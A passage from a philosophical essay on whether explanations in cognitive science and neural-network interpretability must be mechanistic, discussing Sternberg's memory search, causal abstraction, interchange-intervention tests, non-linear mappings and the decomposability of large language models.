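Shapiro (2017), in *Mechanism or Bust?*, disputes the claim that all explanation in the cognitive sciences is mechanistic, and uses the experiment to make the point that Rumana later conceded. In his view, an exhaustive search fully explains why the slopes are equal. A neuroscientist might add that the search takes place in a particular part of the frontal lobes. This may be true and interesting, but it adds nothing to the explanation, because the slopes would be equal wherever an exhaustive search took place.

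James Townsend showed in the 1970s that Sternberg's data also fit a search that compares the test digit with every item at the same time. Suppose the comparisons share a fixed amount of processing capacity, so that when n are running, each proceeds at 1/n of full speed. If their durations vary randomly, following an exponential distribution, the average wait until one of them finishes is 38 milliseconds, the same as for a single comparison at full speed. The freed capacity then goes to the remaining n − 1 comparisons, and the average wait for the next one to finish is again 38 milliseconds. The whole search therefore takes 38n milliseconds on average, as in a search that compares the items one at a time. The spread of times around the average is also the same, so more precise timing wouldn't distinguish the two accounts.

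Response times ruled out one kind of search, but they did not settle whether people make the comparisons one at a time or all at once, which is much of what anyone would want to know about a search. Mechanists can use this against Shapiro. On their view, Sternberg's account is unfinished until researchers find out which components do the comparing.

I think this objection proves less than it seems to. Both accounts have people complete every comparison before answering, so both give Shapiro's answer to the question about slopes. Townsend undermined the further claim that people compare one digit at a time. This leaves that claim unconfirmed, but doesn't make it a fragment of some other explanation. Psychologists have since designed behavioural experiments that distinguish many one-at-a-time models from many simultaneous ones, though not every pair. If a brain recording did settle the matter,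 it would do so in favour of one functional account over another, since neither "all at once" nor "one after another" is a description of brain tissue.

The mechanist is still right that when two functional accounts predict the same responses in every test anyone can run from outside, only looking inside the system can tell them apart. For a transformer, part of this particular question is easy to answer, because engineers know from the design that an attention head compares its query with the keys at all earlier positions in one operation.

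### Models whose elements are not parts

Cummins's analyses don't claim to describe a system's components, so leaving them out is unsurprising. Many psychological models do have components, which pass information to each other in a definite causal order. Weiskopf argues that even these models are not sketches of mechanisms, because their components need not be parts of the brain.

One of his examples is ALCOVE, a model of how people sort things into categories. It treats each remembered example as a point in a space whose dimensions are features such as size and colour. A new object activates nearby examples, and the model chooses the category whose examples are most strongly activated. Attention works as a gate on each dimension. If colour matters for the task, the gate stretches the colour dimension, so that objects of different colours count as less alike. Researchers have compared the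 model with a good deal of data on human categorisation. But the brain probably stores its examples across wide areas of cortex, and it may have no specific place that corresponds to a gate.

This would be a serious defect under the strict mapping requirement. Weiskopf replies by applying Craver's own tests for whether a part is real. A real part has a stable set of properties, researchers can detect it in several independent ways and intervene on it, and it exists under normal conditions rather than only in pathological ones. Attentional gates do well on all of these tests. For instance, attention affects judgements of similarity as well as categorisation, and experimenters can change it with rewards or distractions. Weiskopf concludes that the tests distinguish real from invented structure in general, and that being a localised piece of a mechanism is only one way to pass them.

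He has a similar reply to the claim that such a model is a mechanism sketch. A sketch should turn into a description of a mechanism as researchers add detail, but when psychologists refine a cognitive model, they often get a more detailed cognitive model. For example, a 1968 model of human memory had three stores, for sensory, short-term and long-term memory. In 1974 Alan Baddeley and Graham Hitch proposed a model of working memory with a central executive, a sketchpad for visual material and a loop for speech sounds. By 2000 Baddeley had added a buffer for episodes. The new components were functional, like the old ones. This is some evidence that psychologists don't replace functional terms with neural ones as they learn more, although it is only one line of research, and other researchers have tried to locate these components in the brain.

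Weiskopf is less convincing about fictions, which are elements that modellers include knowing that nothing in the brain corresponds to them. John Hummel and Irving Biederman's model of object recognition needs units that represent parts of the same object to fire in synchrony. They connected these units with special links that carry signals at infinite speed, and admitted that this assumption was "clearly incorrect". Weiskopf thinks nothing of interest is lost, since distant areas of the brain do synchronise somehow. That seems right for explaining how people recognise a teapot once its parts have been grouped, but the mechanist's complaint is fair when the question is how the brain groups them, because there the links are only a placeholder.

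In *Function-Theoretic Explanation and the Search for Neural Mechanisms*, Egan discusses models that leave out even more. These models identify a mathematical function that a system computes and explain how, in the system's normal surroundings, computing it amounts to exercising the capacity being explained. For example, when a person reaches for a cup, their motor system may subtract the position of the hand from the position of the cup. If the hand is 10 centimetres to the right of a reference point and the cup is 30 centimetres to the right of it, the hand has to travel the difference, 20 centimetres.

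Much of a functional explanation can come from facts about the surroundings. Shimon Ullman proposed that people see the shape of a moving object by computing the one rigid arrangement of four points that fits three views of them. This works because most objects keep their shape as they move. Studying neurons would not reveal this fact about objects, which also suggests when vision should go wrong.

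Egan's main example against the mapping requirement is the system that keeps the eyes still. People can hold their gaze on an arbitrary point for twenty seconds or more in complete darkness, so the brain must remember where the eyes are pointing. In Sebastian Seung's model, a network in the brainstem receives brief signals about eye velocity and integrates them, or adds them up, to get eye position. Whatever signal arrives, the network's activity settles somewhere along a line of stable states, and each point on the line stands for one eye position. Only the state of the whole network represents the position, not any neuron or group of neurons within it. Egan points out that a whole is not a component of itself, so the model's variable "eye position" corresponds to no component of the mechanism, yet describing the network as an integrator seems to explain a great deal.

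A mechanist could answer that the mapping requirement also allows variables to correspond to activities and features of organisation. Egan thinks that if the requirement amounts to no more than this, it only implies that something in the brain carries out the computation, which nobody denies. At least for artificial networks, this dismisses the answer too quickly. Interpretability researchers often treat a direction in activation space, which is a pattern across many neurons, as a component that they can measure and change. By that standard the position along Seung's line is also a component, and researchers could test whether it plays the role described in the model, so Egan's example is an objection to a narrow idea of what a part is.

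Egan also argues that a mathematical description explains mistakes in a way that a physical one can't. If someone's hand overshoots the cup because the motor system miscalculated the difference, the explanation needs a right answer, and a list of neural events doesn't include one. This is close to Rumana's point about tasks. One objection is that anything can be described mathematically, as Kepler's laws describe the planets. Egan replies that planets don't compute their orbits. They have no cognitive capacity for a mathematical ability to explain, because there is nothing they can succeed or fail at.

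She insists that a full explanation of cognition also needs an account of the neural mechanism, and usually of the environment. But she denies that the mathematical description gets its explanatory force from the mechanism. She is willing to call the description a mechanism sketch, provided people accept that the explanatory force of some sketches doesn't come from the mechanism they leave out.

This position doesn't have to depend on Fodor's claim about multiple realisation. Shapiro's point about Sternberg doesn't require a second mechanism, and would hold even if only human brains searched lists. Shapiro himself raised a dilemma for Fodor's claim in 2000. If two mechanisms for the same function share most of their relevant properties, they aren't really different mechanisms. If they share few, the laws that cover both will be "numbingly dull", such as the law that all mousetraps catch mice.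 Egan answers that a pocket calculator and a brain add in very different ways, and that being able to predict both over a huge range of sums is hardly dull.

### Proportionality

Mechanists agree that explanations may omit detail, but they tend to treat this as a convenience. Stephen Yablo's work on causation suggests a stronger reason for leaving detail out, which is that including it can make a causal claim less accurate. In a 1992 paper he imagined a pigeon trained to peck only at red things. It sees a scarlet triangle and pecks. Did it peck because the triangle was red or because it was scarlet?

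Scarlet is the more detailed answer, and anything scarlet is red. But the pigeon would still have pecked if the triangle had been another shade of red, such as crimson. Yablo describes this by saying that redness *screens off* scarletness from the pecking. He calls a cause proportional to its effect if it meets two conditions.

1. It is *enough*: it screens off every more specific version of itself, so the effect didn't need anything more specific.
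2. It is *required*: no less specific version screens it off, so nothing less specific would have done.

Red is the proportional cause of the pigeon's pecking. Scarlet is too specific, because the pigeon would have pecked at other shades of red too, and being coloured is not specific enough, because the pigeon ignores blue. This depends on how the pigeon was trained, not on a general preference for vague descriptions. If the trainer had rewarded it only for pecking at scarlet, scarlet would have been the proportional cause. It would be true to say that scarlet caused the original pigeon to peck, but a listener could reasonably infer that crimson would have failed.

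James Woodward has proposed a related condition that applies more directly to mechanisms. Low-level detail is conditionally irrelevant to an effect if changing the detail makes no further difference to the effect once the high-level facts that make a difference to it are held fixed. An explanation of that effect can then leave the detail out.

The "Mr Dursley" example meets this condition in one respect. If a model finds the earlier "D" and copies "urs", the output is the same whether it used the circuit that compares tokens or the one that passes along a position. Deleting the previous-token head would stop the first circuit and perhaps not the second, as a mechanist will point out. But the deletion changes the output by preventing the model from finding the match, and the functional account can explain why a model that finds no match doesn't write "urs". Finding the match is a different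 effect, and the heads are highly relevant to explaining it.

Harding, Gerstenberg and Icard (2025), in *A Communication-First Account of Explanation*, go further and measure how good an explanation is by how much better the listener does in whatever decision he faces after hearing it. In one of their examples, a thatched house burns down during a drought, and the fire required both the thatch and the drought. Bob lives nearby under a thatched roof and wonders whether to replace it. Learning about the thatch would rule out as many of the possibilities he is considering as learning about the drought would. But only the information about the thatch helps him decide about his roof, so it is the better explanation for him.

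On this account, match-and-copy may be an excellent explanation for someone writing prompts and a poor one for someone about to edit the network. Harding and colleagues present their view as an alternative to Michael Strevens's. He compares the way scientists communicate to atmospheric distortion in a telescope, and he thinks philosophers of explanation should look past that distortion to the facts themselves. His view allows for one correct level of detail for each phenomenon, regardless of who is asking. On Harding and colleagues' view, it makes little sense to call an explanation complete or incomplete without saying for whom, which counts equally against blanket claims of completeness and blanket demands for mechanisms.

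### Effective theories

Physicists call a description that works without the underlying detail an effective theory. Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025), in *Large Language Models and Emergence*, use fluids as an example. One could in principle predict the flow of water by tracking the position and momentum of every molecule, but fluid dynamics predicts it using only bulk quantities such as mass and pressure. On this view, a coarse description is justified if it is much shorter than the detailed one, still predicts what the system will do, and leaves nothing for the microscopic detail to add to the prediction.

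This is the idea from the pigeon example, applied to a whole theory rather than a single cause. Outside physics, Krakauer and colleagues describe our everyday psychology of beliefs and desires as a successful effective theory, since people often use it to predict and explain what others do while ignoring most of neuroscience.

Their main subject is emergence, the appearance in a system of new properties that call for a new, coarser description. They are sceptical of many claims that language models have emergent abilities, partly because a language model differs from a system like a glass of water. Water molecules are all alike and follow simple rules, so their orderly large-scale behaviour comes from the way they interact. Training adjusts each parameter of a language model individually, using an enormous amount of text that is already highly structured. Good performance might come from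 a compact internal model of the subject or from a vast collection of special cases, and a test score may not distinguish the two.

Krakauer and colleagues therefore want researchers to look "under the hood" as well as at performance, by identifying the coarse variables inside the network and showing that these account for what it does. They discuss OthelloGPT, a transformer trained only on sequences of legal moves in the board game Othello. Its researchers found that its internal activity encoded the state of the board. This looks like a compact model of the game, but Krakauer and colleagues note that a later study described it as a large "bag of heuristics", and they consider the evidence that the network uses the board representation to choose moves weak. Their judgement of that evidence is rather severe, because when the original researchers edited the representation, the predicted moves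 changed to suit the edited board.

Anyone who requires internal evidence concedes something to the mechanist, because someone who holds that a functional account can be complete might have expected successful prediction to be enough, as it seems to be in everyday psychology. Krakauer and colleagues say that it is not enough to show that a language model has an emergent ability. They also say that a claim of emergence in a trained system must describe both the large-scale properties and the local mechanisms that produce them, a requirement to which Piccinini and Craver could hardly object.

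This concession is only partial. The demand applies to claims that an ability is emergent, and someone can explain an output without making such a claim. Krakauer and colleagues want researchers to look inside the network partly to find out whether they can safely ignore the weights and individual activations. They do not want these details to replace the coarse description. If the details can be ignored, the resulting explanation will include the state of the Othello board and leave out most of the numbers that encode it.

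## The view that a functional explanation must match the network's causal structure

Anyone who looks for coarse variables inside a network, as Krakauer and colleagues recommend, needs a way to tell whether they have found them. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) offers a precise criterion, by which a network carries out an algorithm if each step of the algorithm corresponds to some state of the network with matching causes and effects. Researchers can test this by changing a state inside the network, making the corresponding change to the algorithm, and checking whether both give the same output.

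This position lies between the two described so far. Geiger and colleagues agree with mechanists that dividing a computation into steps needs support from inside the system. If a network adds 36 and 59 by way of 86, some state of the network has to play the role of 86. That state may be a pattern spread over many neurons and need not belong to a recognisable component such as an attention head. The explanation can also ignore whatever makes no difference to the steps, much as it can under proportionality.

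### What counts as a match

A causal model consists of variables and rules, where each rule gives the value of one variable from the values of others. The main example in the paper is a small circuit with four inputs, A1 to A4, each of which is 0 or 1. B1 is 1 if A1 and A2 are equal and 0 if they differ. B2 compares A3 and A4 in the same way, and the output C compares B1 and B2. A device that makes this comparison is called an XNOR gate, so the circuit has three of them.

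The task comes from research on animals and children. The subject sees two pairs of pictures and has to say whether the relation within one pair is the same as the relation within the other. The answer is "yes" for two diamonds and two smiling faces, and also for a diamond with a square and a smile with a frown, because the pictures within each pair differ. Humans and chimpanzees can do this, but pigeons have not shown that they can.

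An intervention overrides one of the rules. If someone holds B2 at 1, it no longer depends on A3 and A4, and C depends on B1 alone. In an interchange intervention, the experimenter runs the model on another input, records B2's value, and sets B2 to that value in the original run.

A neural network is also a causal model, in which the neurons are variables and the weights supply the rules. Call the network L, for low-level, and the algorithm H, for high-level. Comparing them requires two mappings. One, written τ, turns a complete state of the network into a complete state of the algorithm. The other, written ω, turns an intervention on the network into an intervention on the algorithm. Let Run(L_i) be the state that the network reaches after intervention i. The two mappings form an *exact transformation* if

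τ(Run(L_i)) = Run(H_ω(i))

for every intervention i that ω covers. The left side describes intervening on the network, letting it run, and translating the result. The right side describes translating the intervention, applying it to the algorithm, and letting the algorithm run. The equation holds if both procedures give the same result. Setting the inputs also counts as an intervention, so the equation covers ordinary behaviour, but it demands agreement about internal changes too.

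*When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that an exact transformation doesn't specify where in the network each variable is. A *constructive abstraction* specifies this by giving each variable of the algorithm its own non-overlapping group of neurons and a rule for reading the variable's value from that group. Some neurons may belong to no group. Causal abstraction is the general name for relations of this kind, in which a simpler causal model gives the same results as a detailed one under matching interventions.

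### A network that compares two pairs

Geiger and colleagues describe a network that matches the XNOR circuit exactly. It has four inputs, two hidden layers of four neurons each, and one output. Every neuron adds up its weighted inputs and gives zero if the total is negative, an operation called ReLU. Writing h for the neurons of the earlier hidden layer and k for those of the later one, the rules are:

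h1 = ReLU(x1 − x2), h2 = ReLU(x2 − x1), h3 = ReLU(x3 − x4), h4 = ReLU(x4 − x3)

k1 = ReLU(h1 + h2 − h3 − h4), k2 = ReLU(h3 + h4 − h1 − h2), k3 = ReLU(h1 + h2), k4 = ReLU(h3 + h4)

y = ReLU(k1 + k2 − 0.99·k3 − 0.99·k4)

The variable B1 corresponds to h1 and h2 together. It is 1 when h1 and h2 are equal, which happens only when x1 and x2 match and both neurons are zero. B2 corresponds to h3 and h4 in the same way. C is 1 when y is zero and 0 when y is positive. The k neurons don't correspond to anything in the circuit.

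Suppose the input is (1, 1, 0, 1). The first pair matches and the second does not, so the right answer is 0. An experimenter then repeats the run but replaces h3 and h4 with their values on the input (0, 0, 1, 1), where the second pair matches.

| | Input (1, 1, 0, 1) | Input (0, 0, 1, 1) | (1, 1, 0, 1) with h3 and h4 from (0, 0, 1, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| h1 to h4 | 0, 0, 0, 1 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |
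| k1 to k4 | 0, 1, 0, 1 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| y | 0.01 | 0 | 0 |
| C according to the network | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| B1 and B2 in the circuit | 1, 0 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| C according to the circuit | 0 | 1 | 1 |

After the replacement, both models answer 1, which is wrong for the input (1, 1, 0, 1). They make the same mistake because the experimenter has put the same false information into both. Observing their ordinary outputs could not have shown this, because any correct method of comparing pairs gives the same outputs.

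A different replacement shows why the circuit can leave out which member of a pair is larger. On the input (0, 1, 1, 0), h3 is 1 and h4 is 0, the reverse of their values on (1, 1, 0, 1). Putting these values into the original run leaves y at 0.01. The network encodes which member is larger, but nothing later depends on it.

The circuit's exact match with this network also depends on the inputs being 0 or 1. On (1, 0, 0.001, 0), both pairs differ, so the output should be 1, but y is about 0.008 and the network outputs 0.

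Egan and Rumana argued that a list of parts leaves out the difference between getting something right and getting it wrong. Geiger and colleagues try to account for that difference. They say an internal state represents something if it carries information about that thing, the system uses the information, and the state can be mistaken. In the altered run, for example, h3 and h4 represent the second pair as matching when it doesn't.

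Mistakes that a network makes by itself are harder to account for. Suppose a trained network follows the circuit except on one input, where it treats two different things as the same. An algorithm that includes this exception matches the network perfectly, and under that algorithm the output is correct. Researchers can call the output a mistake only if they prefer the simpler algorithm, which matches slightly less well. Geiger and colleagues acknowledge this, and suggest that the simpler algorithm may be better for prediction or may describe what the network would move towards with further learning. Either way, the causal match alone doesn't determine what counts as a mistake.

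### Testing trained networks

Training doesn't usually give each variable its own neurons. In earlier work, Geiger and other colleagues trained a network on the pairs task and couldn't find separate groups of neurons for B1 and B2. They did find the two variables after rotating the space of neuron values, which means describing the same values along different axes.

Suppose two neurons have the values 3 and 1, and their sum stores one variable while their difference stores another. On a different input the values are 5 and 1. Copying over the 5 would change both the sum and the difference. To change only the sum, the experimenter keeps the original difference of 2 and takes the new sum of 6, which gives the neurons the values 4 and 2. Distributed alignment search finds suitable axes by training a rotation, while the network's own weights stay fixed, until swapping values along the new axes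 changes the network's output as the algorithm predicts. Geiger and colleagues call such a redescription a translation, and say that a network implements an algorithm if the algorithm is a constructive abstraction of some permissible translation of the network.

A trained network seldom matches the algorithm perfectly, so researchers measure how close the match is. They make many swaps in the network and the corresponding swaps in the algorithm. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) defines *interchange-intervention accuracy* as the proportion of swaps after which the network and the algorithm give the same output. A score of 100% on every possible swap would mean that the network's output always changes as the algorithm predicts. On a yes-or-no task, 50% may be no better than chance.

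An average can hide the fact that the algorithm describes some inputs well and others badly. *Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026) deals with this by linking two inputs whenever a swap works in both directions. It then looks for clusters of inputs that are almost all linked to one another, which separates the inputs the algorithm describes well from the rest.

A plausible algorithm can fail a causal test. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) describes a search for the carried digit in two versions of a model that solved four-digit sums. After training on 1,024 pairs of problems, the best swaps gave the predicted answer on only 1.6% of 64 new pairs for one version and 12.5% for the other. The scores were just as poor on the pairs used to choose between swaps. Perhaps neither version stores the carried digit in the form the search assumed,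 or perhaps the search missed it.

Neuroscientists face a similar question about which mappings to allow when they compare an artificial network with a brain. In 2024, Rosa Cao and Daniel Yamins addressed it by loosening Kaplan and Craver's mapping requirement. *Large Language Models as Modal Models in Linguistics* (Suzuki and Sugawara, 2026) describes two conditions in their version, called 3M++. The model must be a runnable abstraction that takes the same kind of input as a person and broadly predicts what people do. Its internal workings must also meaningfully resemble the brain's at a suitable level of abstraction.

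Cao and Yamins propose mapping models to brains by the same principles that neuroscientists use to map one person's brain to another's. Two people's brains don't correspond neuron by neuron, so it would be unreasonable to expect this of a model. Under their standard, an artificial network can count as a mechanistic model of a brain even though none of its units stands for a particular neuron. The standard is still demanding, and Suzuki and Sugawara conclude that current language models don't meet it as accounts of human language, though they can serve as how-possibly models.

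### Mappings that fit any algorithm

All of this assumes some limit on the mappings. The definition of an exact transformation does not require a rotation, and a network might store information in a more complicated way. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that, given five assumptions, every algorithm for a task is an abstraction of every network that performs the task if any reversible mapping is allowed.

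1. The possible inputs can be put in a list, as all finite texts can.
2. No layer loses any information about the input.
3. In every layer, some state leads to each possible output.
4. The network is large enough to hold the algorithm's variables in the right order.
5. The network gives the right outputs.

The proof works because a hidden state that contains complete information about the input is enough to calculate what the algorithm would do. A complicated enough mapping can do this calculation and substitute a hidden state from which the rest of the network produces the required answer. The mapping then carries out the algorithm, and the network only has to supply information and turn the substituted state into an output.

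Sutter and colleagues tested this on the pairs task, using a network with three layers of 16 neurons each. When the mapping was a rotation, the score for the algorithm that compares both pairs fell sharply in the last layer. Earlier researchers had seen the same pattern and could take it as a clue to where the network stored the results of its comparisons. With a ten-layer neural network as the mapping, the scores were close to perfect in every layer. The most complex mappings scored over 80% even on an untrained network with random weights.

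They also tested Pythia, a family of publicly available language models. The models had to complete sentences by naming the person who receives an object. For example, if Juana and Kristi find a mango and Kristi gives it to someone, the answer is "Juana". The proposed algorithm determines whether the giver was named first or second and answers with the other name. The models with 31 million and 70 million parameters never learned the task, while those with 160 million and 410 million did. Non-linear mappings aligned the algorithm with all of them. The mappings also scored 100% on models with random weights, although such models violate the assumption that the network can do the task.

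The results for the largest model depended on the kind of mapping. The model began to master the task after about 3,000 training steps, but an eight-layer mapping gave nearly perfect scores from the start. With rotations, the score rose roughly as the model learned, as one would hope from a test of what the model does. But this score was sometimes higher than the model's own accuracy, so even a rotation may learn part of the task. Sutter and colleagues lean towards the view that the relevant information is stored linearly, which a search limited to rotations assumes, but say they can't justify this formally.

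Philosophers raised a version of this problem earlier. In 1988 Hilary Putnam argued that, under loose definitions of computation, almost any physical object carries out almost any computation. In 1992 John Searle suggested that, by such definitions, the wall behind him was running a word processor. Philosophers such as David Chalmers replied that a real implementation must have parts with the right causal relations. The new theorem meets that requirement, but its result is still trivial.

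Geiger and colleagues accept the theorem and agree that, if every mapping is permissible, every such network implements every algorithm for its task. They keep the definition because someone who has an abstraction can always, in principle, control the network in terms of the algorithm's variables. But they deny that every true statement about implementation is a good explanation.

They illustrate this with a second circuit for the pairs task. Its variable D1 compares the first pair, and D2 calculates the final answer directly from all four inputs. The output copies D2, and nothing uses D1. A translation can still recover the original circuit by treating D1 as B1 and defining B2 as 1 whenever D1 and D2 are equal. But the interventions become strange. To simulate setting B1 to 1, an experimenter has to hold D1 at 1 and also rewrite the rule for D2 so that it compares only the last two inputs.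 Most people would deny that this circuit works by comparing each pair separately.

According to Geiger and colleagues, people resist contrived mappings because they want explanations that predict what a system will do in new cases. If a child succeeds with shapes and faces by comparing each pair and then comparing the results, the same procedure should work for arrows pointing up and down, as long as the child can recognise when two arrows point the same way. A contrived mapping gives no reason to expect this, because it covers only the inputs it was constructed for.

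Experiments on language models support this reply. When Sutter and colleagues trained a mapping on one set of names and tested it on sentences with none of those names, it scored low. If the mapping had captured a variable for the order of the names, it should have worked on new ones. Geiger and colleagues also cite work showing that variables found with linear mappings help predict how a model will handle unfamiliar versions of a task, such as comparing prices in Turkish lira instead of Canadian dollars.

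They are less convincing when they stress how hard the contrived mappings are to find. In the pairs task, Sutter and colleagues easily found mappings for every algorithm they tried except one that copies one of the inputs, for which every kind of mapping scored about 50%. They easily found mappings even on networks that couldn't do the task, so the difficulty of the search does little to rule out contrived mappings.

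The reply also changes what the position requires. Originally, a functional explanation had to match the network's causal structure. If any mapping is allowed, nearly every algorithm meets that requirement, and the choice between explanations depends on their simplicity and how well they predict the network's behavior on new inputs. Defenders of purely functional explanation already valued both. Geiger and colleagues add that if the algorithm's variables correspond to states the network uses to process many kinds of input, the algorithm's predictions are more likely to hold for untried inputs.

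### Linear mappings can also mislead

One remedy is to allow only simple mappings, such as rotations. This relies on the hypothesis that networks store causal variables linearly. Geiger and colleagues know of no pretrained large language model found to store a causal variable non-linearly. But researchers have found non-linear storage in small recurrent networks, which process a sequence one item at a time. When trained to repeat a list of symbols, some of these networks stored a symbol's identity in the direction of a vector and its position in the vector's size, which a researcher who allowed only rotations would miss.

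More recent work shows that simple mappings can also find variables that a network doesn't use. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) begin with an imaginary language model that correctly chooses "is" or "are" according to whether the subject is singular or plural. They add a neuron that registers whether the subject is male or female but has no outgoing connections, so the model behaves exactly as before. Sentences about women and sentences about men then have different values along a direction halfway between this neuron and the direction that controls the verb. Swapping those values also moves the model along the verb direction, and a big enough move changes "is" to "are". An interchange test could then wrongly suggest that the model chooses the verb by gender.

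A parasite feature links a direction that distinguishes the inputs to an unrelated direction that steers the output. A linear mapping can provably produce one whenever the inputs are separated clearly enough and the output can be steered. A similar result has been proved for rotations, under stricter conditions.

Sutter and colleagues' realistic example is addition in Llama 3.1 8B, a language model from Meta that gets over 99% of two-digit sums right. A plausible algorithm adds the ones, adds the tens, and carries one if the ones come to more than nine. For example, 27 + 64 = 91 needs a carry, but 18 + 11 = 29 doesn't. If the model has a variable for the carry, copying its value from the second sum into the first should change the answer from 91 to 81. In an earlier benchmark, no rotation did this reliably. Sutter and colleagues succeeded with a rotation followed by a linear adjustment of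 just two dimensions.

Other evidence suggested that the researchers had not found the carry. In those two dimensions, one direction separated sums with a carry from sums without one, and a perpendicular direction moved the answer up or down by ten. Erasing both dimensions lowered accuracy only from 99.1% to 98.8%, while erasing random pairs of dimensions left it at about 99.1%. The researchers could also link the same carry information to changes other than ten, which no sensible method of addition would need. By contrast, in a model that matched verbs to singular and plural subjects, the direction that separated the two kinds of subject lined up with the one that changed the verb.

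The small loss of accuracy is strong evidence, but not proof, that the model doesn't use those dimensions, because networks can sometimes compensate for deleted parts. The result still shows a weakness in interchange-intervention accuracy. A successful swap shows that changing a state is enough to change the output, but not that the network normally relies on that state.

Aleksandar Makelov and colleagues showed in 2024 that an activation swap can combine a direction that has no effect on the output with a dormant one that the network doesn't normally use, and they called the result an illusion. Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues replied that a genuine variable may partly overlap with directions that have no later effect, so such overlap isn't a sign of error. They added that the explanations remain useful for prediction and control. *Position* (2026), a paper on the assumptions behind causal claims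 in interpretability, argues that researchers should state those assumptions openly. One of them is that swapping activations doesn't switch on a dormant circuit. The dispute matters less for the Llama example, because the steering direction need not be dormant. The objection there is that the model's ordinary processing doesn't connect that direction to the carry.

### Several algorithms for one network

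Even an explanation that perfectly matches a network's actual neurons may not be the only one that does. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, studied networks small enough for a computer to check a huge number of possible explanations. One network had two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons, and an output that was 1 if exactly one input was 1, a function called XOR. There are several ways to calculate XOR. One is to check that at least one input is 1 and that they are not both 1. Another is to check whether only the first input is 1 or only the second is.

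The researchers first looked for circuits by deleting parts of the network and keeping every remainder that still calculated XOR perfectly, which gave them 85. They then looked for ways to interpret each neuron in these circuits as a logic gate, such as AND or OR, that matched the neuron's activity. They found 45,543 interpretations in all, an average of about 536 per circuit.

In the other search, they started from two algorithms for XOR and looked for groups of neurons that matched the algorithms' variables. They found 159 mappings with perfect interchange-intervention accuracy, not counting those that repeated a more general one. Both algorithms had perfect mappings, so the test couldn't show which one the network used.

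The problem grew with network size. As the hidden layers went from two neurons to five, the median number of interpreted circuits rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of mappings from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one mapping. Training a network on several logical functions at once reduced the number of explanations, but the effect levelled off after four functions. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 circuits that reproduced their output.

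The researchers had few swaps available to rule out a wrong account, because two inputs of 0 or 1 give only four cases, apart from the small amount of noise they added. A language model has a vast number of possible inputs, so a false account has far more opportunities to fail. Some of the circuits may also reflect real redundancy. If a network contains two subnetworks that can each calculate XOR alone, then both are correct findings about the network. Redundancy doesn't explain why different algorithms passed the same test, however. Méloux and colleagues grant that large language models may behave differently, but think that anyone who expects the problem to disappear there needs to show why.

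Researchers have already disagreed about larger examples. *Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) opens with two studies of the same kind of algorithmic task, a generalisation of modular addition, which proposed incompatible mechanisms for what was apparently the same model. Ayonrinde and Jaburi recommend choosing between such explanations by their virtues, including simplicity, success on data that was not available when the explanation was proposed, and being hard to vary. They score an explanation by the logarithm of the probability it gives to the observed data, minus the explanation's complexity, and count it as hard to vary if no small change to it would raise this score. A ten-layer mapping would do badly if its complexity counted as part of the explanation's complexity.

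Choosing the simplest explanation is unlikely to leave only one in every case. Méloux and colleagues found that more than one circuit remained even after they kept only those with the fewest parts, and they doubt that a single extra neuron is a good reason to reject a completely different account. They suggest stricter tests that also require researchers to justify whatever an explanation leaves out. Alternatively, researchers could accept more than one explanation and require only that each support prediction and control. Physicists already use two formulations of classical mechanics, Lagrangian and Hamiltonian, that seem to describe the world differently but make identical predictions.

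*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) suggests a more modest use of the evidence. It treats identifiability (whether the evidence rules out the alternatives) as a question about which structure can be recovered in every case, not about which entities exist. For example, if every account that passes the tests includes a comparison of the second pair, researchers can say that the network makes this comparison and leave open how it does so.

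This affects the mechanist's claim that looking inside the system would decide between Sternberg's and Townsend's accounts of memory search. Méloux and colleagues could read every value in their network and run any swap they wanted, and two algorithms for XOR still fitted it perfectly. Looking inside rules out many functional accounts that behaviour can't, but which ones depends on the mappings researchers allow and the range of inputs they test.

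## The view that large networks may have no tidy mechanism to find

Mechanists and their opponents disagree about whether a functional explanation needs a mechanism, but both usually assume that researchers could find one if they looked hard enough. Some researchers doubt this for large neural networks. The parts of such a network affect one another, but an accurate account of them might always be too complex to explain anything to a person. If so, it is a mistake to expect that mechanistic detail will eventually fill in a functional explanation.

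Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, argue that a complete description of a language model as one enormous mathematical function would not explain why it behaves as it does in a particular context. For a mechanistic explanation, the system must be divisible into components whose roles stay fairly stable. A clock meets this condition because the same gear always turns the minute hand.

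### Parts without stable roles

Williams and colleagues describe the decomposition of neural networks as a core open problem for interpretability, because neurons, attention heads and parameters often don't match recognisable functions. One suspected cause is superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by spreading each concept over many neurons. Each neuron then helps represent many unrelated concepts.

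Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott's *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025) describes several components whose roles looked stable until researchers tested them more widely. A neuron in BERT, an early language model, seemed to respond to one kind of sentence, but on a different set of texts it responded most strongly to another kind. Researchers at DeepMind spent months identifying the parts of Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, that appeared to handle one task, but those parts did worse when the researchers slightly changed the task's format. A milder form of the problem appears even in the small model with two induction heads, where one head apparently also promotes recurring tokens when nothing matches.

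Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023), in *Representation Engineering*, think it unlikely that circuits can fully explain neural networks, even in principle. They point out that some image-recognition networks keep working after entire layers are removed, and that language models show similar robustness. They call such findings incompatible with a purely circuit-based account, which seems too strong. An aeroplane that can fly on one engine still has a mechanism, and a network may likewise contain backups. Robustness does show that deleting a part is an unreliable way to learn what it normally does.

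In *Does Mechanistic Interpretability Research Provide Mechanistic Explanations?*, the abstract of a 2026 conference talk, the philosopher Joachim Stein starts from the claim that systems with a sufficiently complex structure resist decomposition, so nobody can understand them through mechanistic explanations. Neural networks appear to have such a structure. On this view, either they are less complex than they seem, or mechanistic interpretability does not provide genuine mechanistic explanations. Stein holds that empirical evidence counts against the first option, and that case studies of central results show that these are not mechanistic explanations.

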